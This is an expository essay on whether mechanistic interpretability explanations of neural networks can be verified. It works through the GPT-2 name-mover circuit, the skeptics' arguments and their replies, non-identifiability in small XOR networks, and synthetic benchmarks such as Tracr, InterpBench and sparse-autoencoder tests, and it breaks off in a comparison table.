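# Can mechanistic explanations of frontier AI models be verified? The skeptics' case and the replies

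## What it takes to check an explanation of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by describing the computation its internal parts carry out, rather than only listing which inputs give which outputs. For example, when a language model completes a sentence, the research aims to identify which parts produced the completion and by what steps. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can check such an explanation, especially for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, whose internals usually only the developer can inspect.

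A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic involving two main kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has more than a hundred million weights, and current models have far more. The activations are the intermediate results, which the network computes again for each input. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

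Developers choose an architecture, a body of text and an objective, and an optimisation procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to predict the next token better. The procedure does not record what method the weights come to implement, so a finished model is something like a compiled program that never had source code. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Guessing the method from the behaviour is also unreliable. They cite a small network that learned modular addition (the kind one does on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

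### A head that copies a name

Most readers would continue the line "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how, by studying attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. Some of a head's weights determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token, and others determine what it passes on from there. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. Three of them, the "name mover heads", draw mostly on "Mary" when the model reaches the end of the line, and Wang and colleagues claim that these heads copy that name into the output. The claim that one of the three, head 9.9, copies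 a name from earlier in the sentence is about as small and definite as a mechanistic explanation gets, so it is a good test case for the various checks.

The head is part of a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher says carries out a particular task. This circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the name movers output the other name.

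Wang and colleagues found the circuit using interventions, in which experimenters change an internal part of a network while it runs to see what effect that part has. In a knockout, they set a head's output to zero, or to its average over other sentences. In activation patching, they overwrite a part's activations with those it produced on a different sentence. When the team patched the direct path from head 9.9 to the output with activations from sentences with three random names, the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply.

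Heads are only one way to divide a network into parts. Many researchers prefer features, which are patterns in the activations that they take to represent concepts, such as "the name Mary" or "this name has come up before". Features seldom correspond to single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions because most of them are inactive at any moment. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Applied to head 9.9, it might split the output into a feature for "Mary" and another for women's names generally. It is not known whether the network itself uses such features or whether they are merely a convenient description. Sharkey and colleagues report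 that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstructions of them, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Not everyone accepts that single neurons are the wrong unit. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) describes recent work in which the company Goodfire concluded that neurons are more interpretable than researchers had assumed.

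### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. In the example, picking out head 9.9 is decomposition, "it copies a name" is the description, and validation includes every test that might show the description is wrong. If it is wrong, the researcher revises the description or the choice of parts.

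On this third step, the review says that treating hypotheses as conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in the field. This is self-criticism, since its 29 authors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, and one of them, Arthur Conmy, also co-wrote the name-mover paper. They call validation an important area for the field to improve, but do not call it impossible.

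Checking an explanation is hard because it can be plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. The review lists interpretations that convinced people and later turned out to be false, and cases in which different methods gave different accounts of the same phenomenon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several standard tools, including causal analyses, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) credits mechanistic work with stating testable hypotheses more often than older methods did, but finds that many current interpretations still fall short.

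### What the checks can show about the name claim

Sharkey and colleagues validate a hypothesis by testing whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. A common first step is to describe the part again by a different method and see whether the descriptions agree. For head 9.9, one of the name movers, they agree well. Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate what the name movers would output if they drew only on a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Later, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) applied another weight-based method and also classified the name movers as copying names. But the same analysis found that each of these heads implements many other relations as well, so the claim that they copy names looks true but incomplete.

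A more demanding check is to predict activations and counterfactuals, meaning what will happen after a specific change inside the network. If a head copies names, swapping the name it draws on should swap the name it writes. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ran this experiment on Pythia, a family of openly available models, early in training, when the models still prefer the wrong name. They first selected heads whose removal helped, but noted that this alone did not show copying, since a head might favour the repeated name for a less specific reason. They then changed only the information that those heads picked up at the name's first mention. In all four models tested, the heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name, which is good evidence that those heads copy. Head 9.9 belongs to a different model and would need its own test.

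A failed counterfactual prediction can refute one claim about a component without refuting another. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. This refutes the claim that the model needs these heads, but not the claim that they copy names. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what role it plays, since several accounts of the role may predict the same effect. The paper proposes that researchers commit to an operation before intervening and derive from it which quantities should change and which should not.

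A good explanation should also account for the model's failures, or help someone cause them. The circuit tells the two names apart by detecting which one is repeated, so a passage that repeats both should produce more errors. Wang and colleagues wrote such passages, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model then favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. In control passages with an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not in itself cause the errors. This result supports the account of how the circuit chooses a name. It is fairly weak evidence that head 9.9 does the copying, because any mechanism that relied on detecting repetition would have trouble with the same passages. The team also concedes that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

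Another option is to build a replacement part by hand. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which researchers replaced an image network's curve detectors with simple handmade components. For head 9.9, one would write a few lines of code that find the name not yet repeated and raise its logit, then run the model with the code in place of the head. If the model behaves as before, the description seems to have captured what matters about the head. But deleting the name movers barely changes the model's behavior, so a replacement that did nothing might pass almost as easily. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) ran into this problem in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write short Python programs to imitate where heads direct their attention, and put the programs into working models. Programs of the wrong kind did severe damage, so the test can catch some bad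 descriptions. Yet for the most removable heads, substituting a program worked no better than deleting the head. The programs did better only on heads that detectably affected the model's output. A replacement test therefore needs deletion as its baseline. Their test also covers only where a head draws its information from, while the claim about head 9.9 is equally about what the head passes on.

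Testing on ground truth means comparing an explanation with the correct account of how the network computes. That account is available when people set the weights themselves to run an algorithm they already know. Such a test could show that a method finds a copying head where someone has planted one. It cannot directly confirm anything about head 9.9, which was learned in training, so its value for the claim depends on how closely planted heads resemble learned ones.

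The last test on the list is using the explanation to achieve an engineering goal, such as editing the circuit so that GPT-2 small no longer makes errors when both names repeat. Success would show that the explanation is useful, but a useful edit can rest on a wrong explanation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment in which researchers changed activations along a direction that seemed to carry a known feature and got the expected behaviour, then got the same behaviour using a direction at right angles to it. (Sharkey and colleagues note that other researchers dispute the conclusions drawn from that experiment.) The review's highest standard is that the explanation should help someone do better than the alternatives on realistic tasks that nobody has cherry-picked. For the name errors, one obvious alternative would be further training on the kind of sentences that cause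 them. The review concludes that, in the contests held so far, interpretability techniques "have not proven to be consistently useful".

### Passing a test and being the only explanation that passes

None of these checks rules out a rival explanation that would also have passed. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests set for it, and the name circuit shows how identifiability can fail. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness in a narrow sense, by switching off everything outside the circuit and testing how well the circuit alone did the task. Their circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads, came even closer to the full model, so that score alone gives no reason to prefer the fuller explanation.

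The team therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the model still match when the same heads are removed from both. Removing heads at random revealed no serious mismatch, but a search designed to find bad cases found gaps of up to 87% of the model's original preference. The team acknowledges this as a gap in its understanding. Lin and Liu, who argue that "Validation is not identification", want researchers to also state what must hold for a test to support their causal claim, for instance that patching one head does not activate a parallel route. They audited ten papers, including this one, and found that none had a section on such assumptions. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it is weak evidence of how common the omission is, but the argument for stating these assumptions doesn't depend on how many papers omit them.

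### From small cases to realistic ones

Sharkey and colleagues cite the name circuit as an example of work on a task chosen for its simplicity, and they regard such choices as a danger. Studying a few shared networks in depth, as biologists study fruit flies, lets researchers cross-check each other's results. But a field that studies only toy models, or selected subtasks of larger ones, may end up with methods that fail in the realistic settings where safety is at stake. Sharkey and colleagues call this habit "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys where the light is good. They add that attempts at arbitrary tasks have gone less well. The original work on the name circuit contained a hint of this. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name.

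The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025 ends its discussion of validation with a paragraph that is not in the January preprint by Sharkey and colleagues. In it, they concede that the field may never fully reverse engineer very large networks, because such networks are so complex. Even a correct decomposition might yield parts too complicated or too numerous to use. This concession is about complete accounts of very large networks, so it does not rule out checking a single claim about a single attention head.

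### Three strengths of doubt

Scepticism about verification comes in three strengths, and the name circuit illustrates each. The mildest doubt is that a given explanation has not been verified yet. Wang and colleagues list checks on some of the supporting heads that they left out for lack of time. GPT-2's weights are public, so anyone could run those checks. With a frontier model the same doubt can last much longer, because outsiders do not have the weights they would need to intervene on.

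A stronger doubt is that present methods cannot verify the explanation at all. A full completeness test of the name circuit would have to try every possible subset of its parts, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. Even for GPT-2 small, the team could not test them all and had to sample. Spending more time on the same approach would not help much. Verification would require a better method or a proof that the exhaustive search is unnecessary.

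The strongest skeptical claim is that no method could ever verify such explanations. This requires an argument from principle, for example that many incompatible explanations will always fit the evidence equally well, or that no account of a large model is short enough for a person to check. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's 2025 article against mechanistic interpretability raises a worry like the second. A long record of failed attempts cannot establish the claim, because the next method might succeed, but a single verified explanation of a frontier model would refute it in its general form.

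## Arguments that large models have no single, short explanation to verify

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, raise the worry about length as part of a broader argument that the field deserves less money and attention. The article appeared in May, shortly after Google DeepMind researchers had decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written hopefully of an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. It does not discuss ground truth or synthetic testbeds (networks or datasets that researchers build to have a known explanation), so anything it implies about verification must come from its more general premises.

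### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a "reductionist" approach to today's AI models might be misguided because the models are complex systems. A complex system has a huge number of components, and the many weak, nonlinear connections between them give the whole properties that a handful of components would not have. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists do not trace individual molecules, and few psychologists explain what someone does by adding up the contributions of neurons.

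They then compare models with people. A driver often cannot say why they took one parking space rather than the one beside it, because too many small influences went into the choice. They write that frontier models have reached a similar level of complexity, so it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model's reasoning. They add that the existence of "specific, human-graspable processes" behind AI reasoning is only an assumption.

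The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. Some skeptics argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of recognising pedestrians that if simple rules existed, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

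A longer summary might keep a model's core features, but Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to lose the edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie there.

They hedge most of these steps ("likely intractable", "may be intractable") and never argue that no method could verify a mechanistic explanation. They conclude that, for purposes of strategy, "we should assume it will not work out".

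### Which premises matter for verification

Defenders of the field have mostly disputed the premise about complexity. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford (2025) responds to skeptics in general, without naming the article. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Goodfire, a company whose business depends on the field's success, adds in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that researchers have perfect access to a network and can run as many controlled experiments as their computing budget allows.

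Access to a model's weights makes a large difference to verification, because anyone who has them can rerun the model with one activation changed. Nobody can rerun past weather with one molecule moved. The comparison with the driver is also somewhat weaker, because the driver has only introspection to go on.

The rest of Potts's reply is weaker, because people design only the training procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who side with Potts in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, concede that understanding remains elusive even though researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat every experiment. A deployed model is also not always a closed system, since it may search the web or run code, and its behaviour can unfold over thousands of tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods for finding circuits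 explain the choice of a single token. Potts accepts that present approaches may fail and takes this as a reason to find better ones. This is a fair answer to the claim that large models can never be explained, but it does not rebut the claim that present methods cannot explain them.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) do name the article in a footnote to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where they reject the charge of reductionism. They argue that mechanisms nest inside one another. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism or ask how the firing itself works, and both levels are mechanistic. So a researcher can explain a model through large-scale patterns and still be doing mechanistic work. This seems right, but it does not address the premises about size and edge cases.

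Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this top-down method look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then amplify or suppress them. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour it partly because models often keep their overall behaviour when whole layers are removed, which suggests that single components reveal little. But the claim that a pattern carries honesty is also a claim about a model's internals. It needs much the same checks as a claim about an attention head, which blurs the contrast between the two approaches. A reader commenting under their article described a case in between. In a language model with 3 billion parameters, 13 of 15 features barely affected the predictions when removed, but some groups of features that fired together had two to seven times the effect of the best single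 feature.

The premise about size concerns a summary of a whole model, so it leaves small claims such as "head 9.9 copies a name" untouched. Testing does not require brevity either, because a computer can derive predictions from a description far too long for anyone to read. Hendrycks and Hiscott want an explanation that ideally fits in a person's short-term memory, which is a requirement on understanding more than on verification. (The two can come apart in an unwelcome way: an explanation that only a computer can follow might pass every test and leave nobody any wiser.)

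Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. A network that handles new data well must have learned regularities in its training data, which can be compressed. This gives some reason to expect explanations shorter than the weights, though not necessarily as short as a paragraph. They also endorse the maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. The acceptable length of an explanation therefore depends on how much error its user can tolerate.

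The premise about edge cases is the most serious one for verification. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9% of a million test inputs. The thousand failures might be harmless, or they might include the one situation in which the model does something dangerous. Worse, the test set might not contain that situation at all. A partial remedy is to state the range of inputs for which an explanation is meant to hold, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness requires. An explanation verified on ordinary text would then count as verified only for ordinary text. Behavioural testing has the same problem, and so does representation engineering, where a single direction standing for honesty is an extremely compressed description.

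The two sides agree more about whether human-graspable processes exist than the tone of the debate suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat their existence as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. The conjecture fails if networks rely heavily on "alien concepts", which no effort or translation could make comprehensible to people. The preprint of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* states that it offers no arguments for the principle, and that the field would face insurmountable obstacles without at least the weak form. Goodfire points to encouraging cases, such as language models that add numbers by arranging them along helices and rotating.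 Such cases show that humans can grasp some of the processes, but not that they can grasp most of them, as the weak form requires.

Even if the conjecture is false, checking could still be possible, because good tests would show that short explanations of the affected behaviour are wrong.

### Explanations that failed their tests

Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the field's record. By their account, companies and research institutes have put millions of dollars into interpretability over a decade and a half, and none of the exciting findings has held up. One of their examples is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron and saw a compelling pattern in them. In a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

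Another example is Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, more than five hundred times as many as GPT-2 small. After months of intensive work, a team found a group of components that seemed to carry out a task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the explanation was at best partial. The article also covers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. In a 2020 study, the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

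Most of this record is evidence against the strongest skeptics' view that claims about a network's internals can't be tested. Researchers tested the claim about the BERT neuron on new sentences, and its prediction failed. The Chinchilla team found where its explanation stopped working, in a model far larger than those usually studied.

Refuting a claim is easier than confirming one, however. The BERT pattern looked sound until someone changed the dataset, and nobody knows which datasets would be enough to confirm an explanation. The record therefore supports a milder skepticism. Researchers have often announced explanations before testing them hard, so a newly published one deserves fairly little trust. It is difficult to say how little, because Hendrycks and Hiscott selected failures and did not count the explanations that survived. Such a count would include the copying claim about head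 9.9, which two analyses of the weights support.

The result for sparse autoencoders is a different kind of evidence because it concerns usefulness. A dictionary of features could perform worse than a baseline and still describe something real in the network. Potts's admission that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer also concerns usefulness, as does DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse engineering towards practical goals, which Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

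### A definition of faithfulness

An explanation can be verified only if there is something for it to be right or wrong about, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is. They define a network's "ur-explanation" as the idealised explanation of its behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. An actual explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this ideal. Concretely, the activations it implies at each layer should closely match the network's real activations on those inputs.

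Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness more strictly than Wang and colleagues did when they measured it for the name circuit, where only the output had to agree. An explanation that predicted every answer correctly but got all the steps wrong would fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition.

Even if faithfulness is well defined, it can be hard to measure. In an appendix to the preprint that is not in the published paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that it is "not immediately clear" how to evaluate faithfulness in practice. They suggest adapting an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if those theories were far from true. Likewise, if an explanation keeps predicting the activations layer after layer, and the activations play their supposed roles under intervention, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong.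 They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how many wrong explanations would predict equally well. If there are thousands, it would be unsurprising for one of them to pass. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) themselves describe two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model.

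### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to count competing explanations. They borrow identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters, and ask whether explanations are unique in the same way. They call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

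Counting every candidate is feasible only in a tiny network. The team trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function of two inputs, A and B, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Such a network can't compute XOR in a single step, so the explanation has to give the intermediate steps. The network might compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. Or it might compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true.

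The team tested two common research strategies. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts. The researcher judges the circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different output from the full network. The team found 85 circuits with zero error. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates whose values always matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

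The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researcher sets an intermediate value in the algorithm, such as "A or B", to what it would be on another input, and makes the corresponding change to the neurons that supposedly hold that value. Interchange accuracy measures how well the two outputs agree after these changes, with 1 being a perfect score. The team tried only two of the 56 XOR algorithms on their list. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements in total.

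The truth about the network is still knowable despite these numbers, because every weight is open to inspection and a person could work through the arithmetic by hand. Suppose one neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts both 1 and 2 as "on" will read it as an OR gate, and one who counts only 2 as "on" will read it as an AND gate. Both readings fit the activations, even though nothing about how the neuron adds its inputs is hidden. A further test might favour one reading by checking whether the next layer treats an activation of 1 more like a 0 or more like a 2. Non-uniqueness is always relative to the tests applied so far, so it does not put the truth beyond every possible test.

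Something similar is true of the circuits. The experiment verified that each of the 85 subsets is enough to compute XOR, but it could not verify that the network computes XOR through one particular subset. Williams and colleagues' point about nested levels does not remove this problem, because Méloux and colleagues held the level of description fixed.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues distinguish non-identifiability from misspecification, in which even the best available explanation fits poorly. Hendrycks and Hiscott in effect predict misspecification for large models, since they expect that no short enough explanation will fit. The XOR experiment shows non-identifiability, where too many explanations fit. One model can have both problems at different levels of precision. If an explanation of the adding neuron must reproduce its exact activations, the OR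 and AND readings both fail and only "it adds" remains. But requiring that much exactness everywhere makes an explanation longer, and at the extreme it becomes a copy of the weights. The goal of a single explanation is therefore in some tension with the goal of a short one.

An obvious way to choose between rival explanations is to prefer the simplest. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a refinement that scores an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data, minus a measure of its complexity. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small edit would improve this score. Requiring this would eliminate many candidates, though several quite different explanations might each be hard to vary. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether an entirely different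 explanation should be dismissed because it uses one more node. They see more promise in combining several kinds of test and in requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, including a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. They leave open whether a unique explanation is necessary or even achievable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions, and some users of an explanation may care only that it is useful.

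It is unclear how far these counts apply to large models. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These are undercounts, since the team had to skip the denser circuits. But the counts fell as networks learned more logic gates at once, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. The team had expected a network with more tasks to use its activations more efficiently, leaving less room for alternative interpretations. Frontier models are far wider and also perform far more tasks, so the two trends push the count in opposite directions, and nobody can extrapolate from five neurons and six gates to tell which effect would be larger.

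XOR is also an unusually easy test for a wrong explanation to pass, because it has only four combinations of inputs (though the team added some random noise). Méloux and colleagues also tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least that many. However, those layers were only three neurons wide, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of width.

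Méloux and colleagues caution that toy networks differ drastically from large language models and that non-uniqueness may not arise in the larger models. They add that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale needs to show why. Early evidence from ordinary language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that non-uniqueness persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, while *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds alternative circuits less common when a model is confident of its answer.

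## Tests on networks whose answer is known in advance

Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations that fitted their XOR network, but they had no known answer to show which one a good method should return. The builders of a synthetic testbed choose how it computes, so they know the correct explanation in advance. However, the worry that Sharkey and colleagues have about toy models also applies to these testbeds.

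### Writing an algorithm into a network

The simplest way to get a network whose answer is known is to build it without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One of the programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiler works out which intermediate values the program needs, in this case whether the current token is an x and the running fraction, and which depend on which. For each value it takes a ready-made component from a library. A calculation on a single position becomes a multilayer perceptron (a layer that processes each position separately), and a step that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. The compiler then assigns the components to layers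 and fills in the weights. On the input "xacx", the perceptron writes 1, 0, 0, 1, and the attention head averages those values over the positions so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

In a compiled network, each value gets its own space in the activations, so anyone can read the computation directly from them. Trained networks are much messier. Lindner and colleagues concede that their compiled models are "not necessarily realistic", and they tried compressing them into fewer dimensions to force superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and that the empty components stay empty after compression.

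Gupta and colleagues instead train a network to follow a chosen algorithm. They decide in advance which part of the network should hold which of the algorithm's values. During training, they make the paired swaps that Méloux and colleagues used as a test, changing a value in both the algorithm and the network, and penalise the network if the two outputs differ. Earlier researchers also trained networks this way, but a network could pass even if parts with no assigned role helped compute the answer. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swap the activations of unassigned parts and penalise the network if its answer changes. They train their 16 main networks until each one passes both tests every time on a separate set of inputs.

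The extra penalty removes one source of the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found, because a rival circuit in the unassigned parts would have an effect that the training penalizes. But the guarantee covers only inputs like those used for the task. On other inputs the unassigned parts may do anything, so the worry about edge cases applies even to a network that someone designed.

The collection contains 86 networks. In 85 of them the algorithm comes from a compiled program, and the last implements a simplified version of the name circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Researchers know which layer of that network moves the name because Gupta and colleagues assigned it that task. Known answers like this one help researchers choose between methods. An earlier comparison of two circuit-finding methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, had not produced a clear winner, but on the 16 main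 networks ACDC was clearly better, with a p-value of about 0.0004.

Both tools are old by the field's standards, and researchers now mostly build on them. A later collection of programs, TracrBench, supplied 59 of InterpBench's algorithms. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave AI agents 84 of the InterpBench circuits and asked them to explain what each of the 163 components does. The agents inspected a component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal with interventions. The best agent chose the right one of five role labels for 79% of components, but the highest score for written descriptions was only 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually began with sensible hypotheses and went wrong while testing them. On an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, a language model trained in the ordinary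 way, the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly, but these explanations could only be judged against human analysis because the circuit has no source program.

### Realism against certainty

Researchers who train a testbed network realistically can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they had in mind. They can force it to learn a particular algorithm, but then ordinary training may not produce anything similar. Tracr gives up nearly all realism for certainty about the algorithm, and InterpBench recovers some of that realism.

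The problem may be solvable, because realism comes in degrees and builders can check it. Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks and disabled the parts that ACDC classified as irrelevant at various thresholds. The accuracy of the InterpBench networks tracked that of the ordinary networks more closely than the accuracy of compiled networks did. Builders could use checks like this one to keep improving a testbed.

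Even so, a high score on a testbed means less than a high score on a programming benchmark. A model that passes a programming test has written working code, whereas an interpretability method that passes on InterpBench has explained a small network that does one task, often with only one or two components that matter. If researchers tuned their methods only to raise the score, the methods might explain InterpBench's networks well but not other networks.

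### Recovering invented features

InterpBench is not very useful for testing sparse autoencoders, because each of its networks performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition. Researchers often test autoencoders on synthetic activations instead of activations from a network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features. To measure recovery, they checked whether the learned dictionary contained a direction close to each true feature, for instance with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction).

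When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none; BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues then gave the features long-tailed frequencies, as in real models, so that the most common appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK's recovery fell to 43%. The other three improved to between 7% and 9%, almost entirely by finding the most common features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. An autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the features that generated them, so good reconstruction does not show that it has found the right features.

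It is less clear what this experiment implies for autoencoders on real models, because the result depends heavily on the artificial data. One change to the frequencies more than halved TopK's score. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since they left out the correlations between real features. But their data are also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the typical feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, by a rough calculation. In *SynthSAEBench*, the figure is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) estimate is about what a billion features would produce in a language model with 2 billion parameters.

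Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also made their artificial data more lifelike by correlating its 16,384 features and arranging many of them in hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They measured how well each learned feature predicts when its true counterpart is active, using the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. The best autoencoder design scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the answers scored 0.97, so the autoencoders failed to extract all the available information.

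Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that real models are at least as hard as this test. Autoencoders rely on the assumption that features are directions in the activations, and the test is built so that this assumption holds, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. That is a reasonable argument about failures, but success on the test is much weaker evidence that a design will work on a real model. They also made the autoencoders four times too small for the data, because they consider real ones too small as well, and this pushes an autoencoder to blend features together. Someone who doubts that real autoencoders are that undersized could attribute part of the failure to this choice.

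Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka was the best design on SynthSAEBench, though it had been among the worst on the data of Korznikov and colleagues. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last and TopK came first. But they kept their own training settings and used a different recovery score, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested plain TopK. Even with the same data and a complete answer key, researchers evidently need to agree on how to train and score autoencoders before they can settle which is best.

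There is some evidence that SynthSAEBench resembles real networks. Several patterns from autoencoders trained on language models reappear in it, including that Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct poorly but score well on other measures. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include. They also had to guess quantities such as the number of features.

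### Testing the tests

In the other half of their study, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations, mainly from the language model Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features. They tested whether the usual quality measures can distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from baselines whose training was severely restricted. For these baselines, they froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, or held them close to those values, and trained the rest. The table compares fully trained autoencoders with the baselines whose scores came close to theirs.

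| Measure | What it tests | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How much of the variance in the activations the autoencoder explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
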